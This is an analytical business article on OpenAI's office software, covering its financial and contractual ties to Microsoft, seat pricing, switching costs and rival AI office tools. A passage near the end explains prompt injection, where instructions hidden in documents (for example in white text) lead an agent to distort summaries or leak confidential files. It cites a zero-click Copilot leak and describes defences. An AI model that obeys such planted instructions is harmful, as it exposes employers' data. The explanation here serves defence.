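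Amazon has invested about four times as much cash in OpenAI as Microsoft has. It has paid the full $50 billion it promised and holds roughly 5% of the company, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, and the chipmaker Nvidia each promised $30 billion in the same round. SoftBank had already invested about $35 billion and said in February that it expected to own about 13%.

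| Shareholder | Share of OpenAI | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% in March 2026; perhaps 23% after the new round | $11.8 billion paid by March 2026, of $13 billion promised |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% in October 2025, before the new round | Did not buy its stake |
| SoftBank | About 13% expected | About $65 billion, including promised money |
| Amazon | Roughly 5% | $50 billion paid |
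| Nvidia | About 3.5%, if $30 billion bought shares at the $852 billion valuation | $30 billion promised |

Microsoft has a larger stake in OpenAI than SoftBank does, despite investing about a fifth as much money, because it invested when OpenAI was worth much less. Microsoft can therefore fairly be called the "largest shareholder", but "largest investor" is misleading unless it refers to the size of the stake.

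### What the contract allows

Microsoft's rights come from a commercial contract as well as from its shares. The companies revised the contract in October 2025 and again on April 27, 2026. The April revision appears to be the only one they have announced this year. Both companies have published short summaries of the terms, and Microsoft's (2026) matches the one in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*.

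Several of the October terms depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. An independent panel would have had to verify any claim by OpenAI to have achieved AGI. Under the April amendment, the most important payments no longer depend on AGI.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
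|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032; exclusive until AGI | Until 2032; not exclusive |
| Revenue share paid by OpenAI | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, at the same rate, up to a total cap |
| Revenue share paid by Microsoft | Not mentioned in the summary | Ended |
| Clouds that OpenAI's products may run on | Azure only for the API until AGI; any cloud for most other products | Any cloud, but products normally come to Azure first |
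| OpenAI's purchases from Azure | A further $250 billion | No change mentioned |

Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service, which rents out computers in data centres. An API is a connection that lets other companies' programs use OpenAI's models.

Neither summary of the contract includes a term that prevents OpenAI from selling office software. The terms in the October summary allowed OpenAI to run products other than the API on any cloud, so Microsoft had accepted that OpenAI would sell software directly to customers. The full contract could contain a restriction that the summaries omit, but this is unlikely because OpenAI launched Space and ChatGPT Slides at public events and Microsoft does not appear to have objected.

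The companies' known disagreement this year was about where OpenAI's products would run. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft for its customers, explains that in February OpenAI made Amazon's cloud the only outside cloud service that could distribute Frontier, its platform for AI agents. OpenAI also planned to buy a large amount of computing based on Amazon's own chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not sue, and the April amendment then let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud.

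Microsoft may build OpenAI's models into products that compete with ChatGPT, and already does so in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Under the October terms, its rights cover the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code that runs the model, so Microsoft can run the models itself. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end sooner than its rights to the models, in 2030 at the latest.

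The licence also covers OpenAI's "products", but neither summary defines the word. The October terms exclude consumer hardware but not office software. Microsoft may therefore have rights to some of the technology behind ChatGPT Slides, possibly including any code that OpenAI acquired with NextSlide. Those rights would probably be of limited use to Microsoft, because PowerPoint already has a far more extensive editor.

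Microsoft can also compete with its own models. Since October 2025 it has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, June 2026) described how it was using that freedom.

The April amendment gave OpenAI a stronger reason to sell its own office software. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI a share of some of its revenue, though the summaries don't list the products covered. Now OpenAI gets no revenue share when Microsoft wins customers with OpenAI's models. OpenAI can still gain from a new ChatGPT subscriber, even after paying Microsoft's share.

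### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing and the cost of developing models, and gives it a share of revenue, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent*.

A source with knowledge of the deal told CNBC that the revenue share is 20% and that the April amendment did not change it (Quartz, 2026). Neither company has published the rate or the cap. Particle News puts the cap at $38 billion, but it is an aggregator, which is a weak source for such an important figure. At 20%, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion in revenue. It is unclear whether payments made before April count towards it.

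The Azure purchases are much larger. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to spend $250 billion on top of its earlier commitments, and the summary gives no deadline. According to Windows Central, OpenAI accounted for about 45%, or $281 billion, of the $625 billion that customers had contracted to spend with Microsoft as of January 2026. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* shows that the total for all customers had grown to $677 billion by September, and that Microsoft expected to receive about 30% of it as revenue within a year.

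OpenAI has become one of Microsoft's most important customers. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share. This was most of Microsoft's AI business, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*, which cites Bloomberg. In the following quarter, Microsoft recorded $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its revenue. This was more than it earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

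These are sales, not profits, and Microsoft has to build and run data centres to earn most of them. It also has to collect the money, and OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion at the end of June, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. Some unpaid bills are normal between large companies, but this debt was about a quarter of the year's sales to OpenAI.

As a shareholder, Microsoft has a reason to want OpenAI's office business to succeed. OpenAI needs revenue to pay for the computing it has ordered, and companies that buy ChatGPT for their whole staff are a steadier source of money than new investors. Microsoft would prefer that revenue to come from customers who were not already paying for Microsoft 365.

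### What the companies say about competing

Microsoft first named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report for the 2024 financial year, published in July 2024. The report listed OpenAI as a competitor in AI products and search advertising, but not as a competitor to Office.

Microsoft stopped naming competitors in these lists a year later. In its 2025 report, Microsoft says only that Office competes with groups such as software vendors and "AI-first application companies", and Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the latest annual report, uses the same words. OpenAI fits the description, but Microsoft first used the phrase more than a year before Space launched, so it cannot be a response to Space. In the latest report, Microsoft also says that many competitors to its AI products "are also current or potential partners", which describes OpenAI well.

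Microsoft's other signals before Space launched were mixed. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, criticised AI laboratories such as OpenAI, and the company warned that a few proprietary models could capture the value of entire industries, The Decoder reported. Yet one of its executives told staff to use OpenAI's model by default for their own work, according to The Next Web.

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have commented publicly on the competition between them since Space launched on September 29, and Microsoft does not seem to have responded to Space or Slides. OpenAI uses the phrase "shared surface," which avoids the comparison with Microsoft 365. InternetUA wrote that the two companies were becoming more alike, as OpenAI moved into workplace software while Microsoft and other software companies released more AI products.

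Both companies have good reasons to stay quiet. OpenAI needs Microsoft's cooperation for its add-ins in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft would gain little by publicly attacking a customer that supplies a ninth of its revenue.

### A customer switches a $30 seat

Suppose a company cancels one Microsoft seat (a paid licence for one user) that costs $30 a month and buys a ChatGPT seat at the same price. Microsoft loses $30 in monthly sales. It can recover some of this through its share of OpenAI's revenue, OpenAI's extra spending on Azure and its stake in OpenAI.

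The contract supplies only some of the numbers, so the calculation needs assumptions:

- The customer changes nothing else, and both companies receive the full $30.
- Microsoft saves $6 a month by no longer serving the user, so it loses $24 in profit.
- The 20% revenue share applies to the whole price of the ChatGPT seat.
- OpenAI spends $10 on computing for the new user, half of it on Azure.
- OpenAI spends another $4 on support, payment fees and sales.
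- Microsoft makes a 40% profit on what it sells through Azure.
- Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, and each extra dollar of OpenAI's profit is worth 27 cents to it.
- Taxes and interest do not matter.

The 20% rate and the 27% stake come from the reports above. The costs and the Azure margin are guesses, chosen to make the calculation easy to follow.

OpenAI pays Microsoft a revenue share of $6 and buys $5 of extra computing from Azure. Microsoft therefore recovers $11 of the $30 in lost sales, or 37%. The revenue share is almost all profit, but only $2 of the $5 in Azure sales is profit. OpenAI has $10 left after its payments and costs, and Microsoft's 27% of that is worth $2.70. Altogether, Microsoft recovers $10.70 of the $24 in lost profit, or 45%.

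This result is optimistic for Microsoft because it assumes that each new ChatGPT seat increases OpenAI's total payments, which may not be true. If OpenAI will reach the revenue-share cap before the end of 2030 anyway, it pays the $6 earlier rather than paying more in total. And if OpenAI has already committed to more Azure computing than it would otherwise use, the new user fills capacity that OpenAI has to pay for regardless.

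In that case, Microsoft recovers no sales over the life of the contract. But OpenAI makes more profit on the seat, because its extra costs are only $5 for computing elsewhere and $4 for support and sales. It keeps $21, and Microsoft's stake in that is worth $5.67.

| Monthly effect on Microsoft | Each seat adds to OpenAI's payments | OpenAI reaches the cap anyway and has already committed to the Azure computing |
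|---|---|---|
| Sales lost | −$30.00 | −$30.00 |
| Revenue share | +$6.00 | $0 |
| Azure sales | +$5.00 | $0 |
| **Change in sales** | **−$19.00** | **−$30.00** |
| Profit lost on the Microsoft seat | −$24.00 | −$24.00 |
| Profit from the revenue share | +$6.00 | $0 |
| Profit from Azure | +$2.00 | $0 |
| Share of OpenAI's profit | +$2.70 | +$5.67 |
| **Change in profit** | **−$13.30** | **−$18.33** |

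Under these assumptions, Microsoft recovers between 24% and 45% of its lost profit, or 20% to 43% if its stake is now 23% instead of 27%. The actual share may well be nearer the lower end, since $190 billion is not a large total for several years of revenue at a company growing as fast as OpenAI. The part from the stake is the least certain, because Microsoft receives no cash from it until OpenAI pays a dividend or Microsoft sells shares.

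The result depends heavily on which product the customer gives up. A company that drops an AI assistant but keeps Word, Excel and Outlook remains a Microsoft customer and may start using the assistant again. If it drops the whole suite, Microsoft also loses the chance to sell it other products, a loss the calculation doesn't include.

The money Microsoft gets back slightly weakens its incentive to keep the customer. With no ties to OpenAI, Microsoft could discount the seat by up to $24 and still be better off than if the customer left. In the optimistic case, it should stop at $13.30, because a larger discount would cost more than losing the customer to ChatGPT. Microsoft could justify a bigger discount for a customer who might switch to Google, since it has no comparable share in Google's sales.

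Competition authorities worry about shareholdings between rivals partly for this reason. The Next Web noted that the EU and the UK have scrutinised Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, and argued that the partnership becomes harder to explain when the partners compete in Microsoft's core market. The calculation partly supports that concern, but Microsoft still loses most of the profit on every customer who leaves, so it has good reason to keep improving Microsoft 365.

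For now, Microsoft earns far more from OpenAI than it is likely to lose to ChatGPT's office suite. If a million users switched, Microsoft would lose at most $360 million a year in sales, about 0.1% of its revenue at the current rate. The $10 billion it received from OpenAI in the September quarter is what about 111 million seats would bring in over a quarter at $30 a month, though Microsoft's profit margin is probably much lower on computing than on office software.

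## Will companies leave PowerPoint for ChatGPT?

Office workers will probably make more of their slides in ChatGPT, but few companies are likely to cancel Microsoft 365 in the next few years. PowerPoint comes in a package with email, spreadsheets and security software, so a company whose staff stop opening PowerPoint usually still pays for it.

### Seats and weekly users

Companies and other organisations had about 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats in October 2026, according to Redmond (2026, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*). That fits Microsoft's own statements. The company reported 450 million in January, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in October that the number had grown 5% in a year (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

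Most of those customers have not bought Microsoft's AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft (2026) reported over 30 million paid Copilot seats in July, about one for every sixteen Microsoft 365 seats. That was double the January total.

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*. But OpenAI reported only more than 7 million paid business seats in *The state of enterprise AI 2025 report* (2025).

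| Product | Number | Date | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | About 470 million | October 2026 | Paid seats at organisations |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Over 30 million | July 2026 | Paid seats at organisations |
| Google Workspace | Over 9 million | 2023 | Paying organisations of any size |
| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion | November 2026 | People who use it in a week, paid or free |
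| ChatGPT for work | Over 7 million | December 2025 | Paid seats at organisations |

A weekly user is anyone who opened ChatGPT that week, even for something unrelated to work. An employer pays for a seat even if the employee never uses it. Google's figure is the number of customers, so a florist with two accounts counts the same as a bank with 50,000.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees with Microsoft 365 seats. It buys ChatGPT seats for 100 of them, and another 400 use the free version at home. It adds 1,000 to Microsoft's count, 100 to OpenAI's business seats and up to 500 to ChatGPT's weekly users, even if nobody there has stopped using PowerPoint.

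Microsoft's 470 million is not a count of PowerPoint users either. Hood said that recent growth came mainly from small businesses and frontline workers, such as shop and factory staff, and many of those workers never make a slide. The Copilot figure, by contrast, undercounts Copilot users. Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* that when Microsoft first published the figure in January, it left out people who used the Copilot Chat that came with their existing subscription.

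The fairest comparison is between Copilot seats and ChatGPT's business seats, since employers buy both to give their staff AI. Around the turn of the year, Microsoft had 15 million seats and OpenAI had more than 7 million. Both have grown since, but OpenAI's figure is from December, which is too old to show whether the gap has closed.

### What a seat costs

A small firm can pay more for ChatGPT than for Microsoft's whole office suite. The ChatGPT prices below come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Courts Business Users With Premium ChatGPT* (2026). The Copilot price is calculated from Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026), which valued 15 million licences at $5.4 billion a year. The others are list prices that Microsoft and Google announced and may have changed since.

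| Licence | Per user per month, billed yearly | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business, Standard | $20 ($25 billed monthly) | ChatGPT, with Space, Pages and Slides |
| ChatGPT Business, Premium | $100 ($125 billed monthly) | The same, with five times the usage |
| Microsoft 365 Business Standard | $14 from July 2026 | Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | $30 in January 2026 | The AI assistant only; needs a Microsoft 365 seat |
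| Microsoft 365 E7 | $99 at launch in May 2026 | The suite for large companies, with Copilot and extra security |
| Google Workspace Business Standard | $14 in 2025 | Google's suite, with its Gemini AI |

These prices give companies little reason to drop Office to save money. A firm that cancels the $14 suite saves $168 per employee a year, minus whatever it then pays for email and spreadsheets. If moving files and learning new programs takes each employee four hours, and an hour costs the firm $50, the move costs $200 per employee. Even if nothing goes wrong, the firm would need more than 14 months to break even.

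A company that keeps Microsoft 365 can, however, save money by adding ChatGPT instead of Copilot. At those list prices, a Standard ChatGPT seat costs $10 a month less than Copilot. Large companies negotiate their prices, so ChatGPT may save them less or even cost more than Copilot.

The monthly price is also becoming a smaller part of the bill. Microsoft charges for some agent work by usage. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that from December 1, Microsoft turned this billing on by default for the Copilot licences it sells to small and midsize businesses, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. OpenAI similarly charges for its Word add-in by the amount of text the model processes. A buyer who compares only monthly prices may choose the more expensive product.

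### Why PowerPoint is hard to leave

The first obstacle is the Microsoft 365 licence. Customers can't get a refund for dropping PowerPoint, so it seems free to anyone choosing a tool for their next deck. ChatGPT Slides has to be enough better to justify paying for a second product.

The PPTX format ties a company to its customers and suppliers as well as to Microsoft. A consultant whose client asks for a PPTX file has to deliver one that works in the client's copy of PowerPoint. ChatGPT can export to PPTX, but the consultant has to check the exported file.

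Templates and macros are harder to move than ordinary slides. A macro is a small program stored in an office file, which a bank might use to pull the day's prices into 40 charts. OpenAI does not list macros among the features of its editors, so someone would have to rebuild each one as instructions for an agent. That may be difficult if the person who wrote the macro has left the company.

Training matters less now because an employee can tell ChatGPT in plain words what to change. But experienced PowerPoint users lose their shortcuts when they switch. The people who prepare board papers tend to be the most experienced, and they have the most influence over which program everyone else uses.

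Security rules and archives give legal and IT departments reasons to stay with Microsoft. Many companies use Microsoft's systems to label files as confidential, keep them for a required number of years and preserve them during a lawsuit. A new workspace has to match these rules before a cautious company will move its records there. ChatGPT can read files where they are already stored, such as in SharePoint, so companies can adopt it more easily without moving their archives, but this also makes it easier to keep Microsoft 365.

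A buyer also has to consider how long a new supplier will maintain its features, especially if the buyer keeps decks for ten years. In its 2025 report, OpenAI promoted custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular job, for repeatable work. Less than a year later, it stopped many Enterprise customers from creating new ones and planned to retire the existing ones from December 11, 2026. Customers can migrate to plugins, a newer feature, but they still have to test whatever they move.

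### Decks that nobody opens PowerPoint to make

All of these obstacles apply to a person making a deck by hand, and an agent could weaken several of them at once. A sales manager who asks for the quarterly slides and receives a finished file doesn't need to know PowerPoint's menus. The agent can also read the old format, follow the old template and do some of the work that macros did.

Companies may stop making some decks altogether. They make many slides only to report figures to people who could not look them up. If a director can ask ChatGPT why sales fell in the West region, or read a page that an agent updates every Monday, the company has less need for a monthly deck. This would hurt PowerPoint more than a better slide editor would, but it would also reduce demand for ChatGPT Slides.

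Microsoft is already preparing for a market in which per-person licences matter less. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October that the business was expanding from subscriptions to usage-based charges. If agents do more of the work, a company may need fewer employees and therefore fewer licences, but it will use more computing.

Growth in paid Microsoft 365 seats slowed slightly, from 6% in the June quarter to 5% in the September quarter. Hood also reported weaker sales of E3, a standard plan for large companies, and of products sold separately. She blamed Microsoft's own sales execution. Space can't have caused the slowdown, because OpenAI launched it one day before the quarter ended. Revenue from Microsoft 365 and related cloud products still rose 17%, partly because customers bought more expensive plans.

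### What happened with Google Docs

Google has already tried to draw office workers away from Microsoft. In 2006 it offered a free word processor and spreadsheet that let several people edit the same file at once in a browser, years before Microsoft's programs could. Google bought two small presentation startups, Tonic Systems and Zenter, in the months before it added slides in 2007. OpenAI's purchase of NextSlide followed much the same pattern.

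Google Docs succeeded without displacing Office. Schools and young companies adopted it widely because they had few old files and little money. Most large companies stayed with Microsoft, which released browser versions of its programs in 2010 and, in 2011, the subscription that became Microsoft 365. Twenty years after Google Docs appeared, Microsoft has 470 million paid seats and is still adding them.

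This history strongly supports the argument about switching costs. Google's product was free and had one clearly better feature, and a huge number of people already used Google's search engine and email. Google won new organisations this way, but most established ones didn't switch before Microsoft copied the feature.

Google Docs is a weaker test of the argument about agents, because it changed where people wrote but didn't do the writing for them. An agent that drafts a deck in ten minutes saves labour, which is worth far more to an employer than easier sharing. But OpenAI doesn't have the head start that Google had. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork, its agent for multi-step tasks, to all customers in June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work.

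OpenAI's best reply is that employees start using ChatGPT before their companies adopt it. In *1 million businesses putting AI to work* (November 2025), OpenAI argued that trials are shorter and rollouts easier when staff already know the product. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts enterprise mojo with 1 million business customers* compared this with how Apple and Google entered companies, through workers who liked their products at home.

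The iPhone comparison is apt, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT will replace Office, because employees who brought iPhones to work kept their Windows computers. ChatGPT could likewise become normal at work alongside Microsoft 365, and OpenAI would still have a large business.

### Microsoft, Google and Anthropic respond

The Next Web's *OpenAI buys NextSlide as it builds an office suite inside ChatGPT* (2026) reduced the contest to a choice between adding AI to existing tools and replacing them with something built around AI. Microsoft now offers some of both. In the autumn it combined Copilot's chat, agents and coding tools in one product that Nadella said had "all of Office built in". A user can start with a request, as in ChatGPT, and finish in PowerPoint.

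Microsoft also doesn't depend on OpenAI for its AI. It developed Copilot Cowork with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and 90% of requests to Copilot go through an automatic mode that chooses a model based on quality, speed and cost. Microsoft reported in July that one of its own models did the most common Excel tasks about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for much less money. If Microsoft's assessment of its own product is even roughly right, OpenAI will find it hard to win office customers with a better model alone, because Microsoft can offer the same model, a rival's or a cheaper one.

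Large employers are buying Copilot. Volkswagen plans to give it to more than 330,000 employees, and NHS England is rolling it out to 505,000 after a trial in which, according to Microsoft, staff saved an average of 43 minutes a day. These figures cover planned and purchased licences, some of which will go unused. Microsoft said that daily use had grown more than fivefold in a year, but Millward noted that it gave no new number of users in October.

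Google has put its Gemini AI into the programs its customers already have. Google Slides has a side panel where users can ask for a new slide in the deck's theme, an image or a summary. Gemini can draw on documents in the user's Google storage, and Google says a button then lists the files it used. This is useful for a sales deck because the manager can see which note a figure may have come from. Google also launched Gemini Spark, an assistant that takes instructions through Gmail, according to The Next Web.

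A company on Google Workspace has less reason to buy ChatGPT than a Microsoft customer does, because its licence includes Gemini, while most Microsoft customers have to pay extra for the full Copilot. To justify the added cost, the Google customer would have to find ChatGPT's decks or agents clearly better than Gemini's.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI inside Microsoft's programs. When OpenAI brought ChatGPT to PowerPoint in May 2026, TechBriefly reported that Anthropic had offered something similar since September 2025. Claude first created PowerPoint files in its own app, and Anthropic added a PowerPoint sidebar in February 2026. PYMNTS described Claude as a favourite among business users, and Karen Webster, the chief executive of PYMNTS, argued that people tend to encounter ChatGPT at home and Claude at work. If she is right, many companies that want a second AI alongside Copilot may choose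 Claude without considering ChatGPT's editors.

Microsoft gains from that too, because it owns shares in Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Its Anthropic shares brought it a $3.2 billion gain in the June quarter.

### What became of the presentation startups?

ChatGPT could already make slide decks in July 2025, when NextSlide was just starting out. The startup spent most of its short existence competing with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people had on their phones, before its founder sold it to OpenAI.

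Tome, an early AI presentation tool, attracted millions of users but had trouble getting them to pay. It closed its slide product in spring 2025 and switched to making software for salespeople. But Gamma, which makes decks, documents and simple websites from a prompt, grew. In November 2025 it announced annual revenue of more than $100 million and a valuation of $2.1 billion.

Competition from the large AI companies probably didn't drive Tome out of the market, because Tome left before ChatGPT's agent could make decks. Microsoft and Google had AI in their slide programs by then, but Gamma faced the same competitors and kept growing. A startup with many paying customers seems able to survive a free or bundled rival. Such a rival is more dangerous to a startup that still has to find customers, such as NextSlide. Three companies are too few to establish a rule, and Gamma's announcement came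 almost a year before ChatGPT Slides.

Canva, an Australian design company, is better protected because slides are only part of what it sells. A marketing team can use it to make a deck, a poster and social media pictures with the same logo and colours. In October 2025, Canva became one of the first companies with an app inside ChatGPT. The app brings it customers, but OpenAI can now offer those customers its own slide editor.

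Specialists can still do well where design matters more than a company's existing files. A startup that only turns notes into ordinary business slides has little left to sell, since ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude all do this.

### What an employer has to trust

A company that moves its work into ChatGPT needs to know who can see each file. Colleagues can't see an employee's private chats, but the employer may be able to. Employees can lock a chat with a PIN to keep it out of their history and search, but the company can still retrieve it through its compliance records.

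Connected accounts are a greater risk than sharing, because ChatGPT has the same access as the user, and many employees can open far more files than they know. For example, a list of salaries could sit for years in a folder that the whole company can read, unnoticed because nobody searches for it. An agent gathering material for a deck about staffing could find it in seconds. Copilot and Gemini create the same problem, so a company should fix its file permissions before it adopts any of the three.

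OpenAI has added ways to narrow this access. Since October, administrators at some Enterprise customers have been able to limit what ChatGPT reads from Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and Outlook, and to exclude emails with certain confidentiality labels. They can also choose which plugins each role can use. Some riskier features are off by default. For example, a website built in ChatGPT can't use employees' connected accounts until an administrator allows it, and even then it can only read from them.

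Permissions can't fully protect against hidden instructions in documents, an attack known as prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a file as one stream of text, and it doesn't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from text in the file. An attacker can hide instructions in a document, perhaps in white letters on a white background. An employee who asks for a summary won't notice them, but the agent may follow them.

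The damage depends on what else the agent can do. If it can only read the one document, the attacker may distort the summary. If it can also search the company's files and send email, the attacker may steal confidential material. In 2025, security researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft fixed that flaw, but nobody has completely solved the general problem.

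Employers can limit the harm by giving an agent access only to the files a task needs, and by requiring a person to approve anything that leaves the company. Nadella described Microsoft's approach as separating "intelligence from authority", meaning that software outside the model determines what an agent may do. This is sound because such controls still work when someone has manipulated the model. But an agent that needs approval at every step saves little work, and people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them.

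Microsoft's advantage on security is mainly familiarity. Its customers' files, identities and rules are already in its systems, so an IT department can add Copilot without trusting another company. OpenAI has to persuade the same department to accept a second store of confidential files.

### Add-ins now, a replacement later

OpenAI sells add-ins to companies that stay with Office, and it sells Space to companies that might leave. The two products compete, since each improvement to the PowerPoint add-in gives its users less reason to try ChatGPT Slides.

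It still makes sense for OpenAI to offer both add-ins and its own editors. The add-ins reach people who will not switch, and the Word add-in earns money each time an Enterprise customer uses it beyond any included allowance. OpenAI turned on Word access by default for these customers from October 1, although a company's Microsoft administrator still has to allow the add-in. Because the add-ins depend on Microsoft, OpenAI has good reason to keep its own editors, which it could still sell if Microsoft restricted the add-ins or made Copilot much cheaper.

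Where the file is stored also matters. A deck edited with the add-in remains a PowerPoint file in the company's own storage, so the same person could later use Claude or Copilot on it. A deck made in ChatGPT Slides stays with OpenAI unless someone exports it. As a team adds comments, permissions and recurring tasks, leaving ChatGPT becomes harder, just as leaving Microsoft is hard now.

OpenAI is also making ChatGPT easier to buy, which helps it slightly against Microsoft's bundle. Since November 9, companies have been able to buy ChatGPT Enterprise through Amazon's cloud marketplace and count eligible spending towards the amount they have already committed to spend with Amazon. A department that has to use up an Amazon budget may find this easier than asking for new money.

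Businesses now supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue, as Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* from remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Quarterly revenue passed $10 billion for the first time in the September quarter, and the business part doubled from the quarter before, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI's quarterly revenue tops $10 billion for the first time, driven by AI for companies"). Blake attributes the growth to coding agents and a new model as well as ChatGPT Work. Space came too late in the quarter to contribute.

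OpenAI lost about $10.9 billion on its operations in the same quarter, and selling more Standard seats would do little to reduce that loss. Ten million more at $20 a month would bring in $600 million a quarter. To cover the loss with these seats alone, OpenAI would need about 182 million more, or about 227 million after paying Microsoft a 20% share of the revenue, even if serving the new users cost nothing. The larger figure is nearly half the number of Microsoft 365 seats.

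Heavy users are more promising. Ten million Premium seats at $100 a month would bring in $3 billion a quarter, although these customers also get five times the usage, which uses more of OpenAI's computing. OpenAI's office business therefore depends more on how many people give ChatGPT enough work to justify the higher price than on how many give up PowerPoint.
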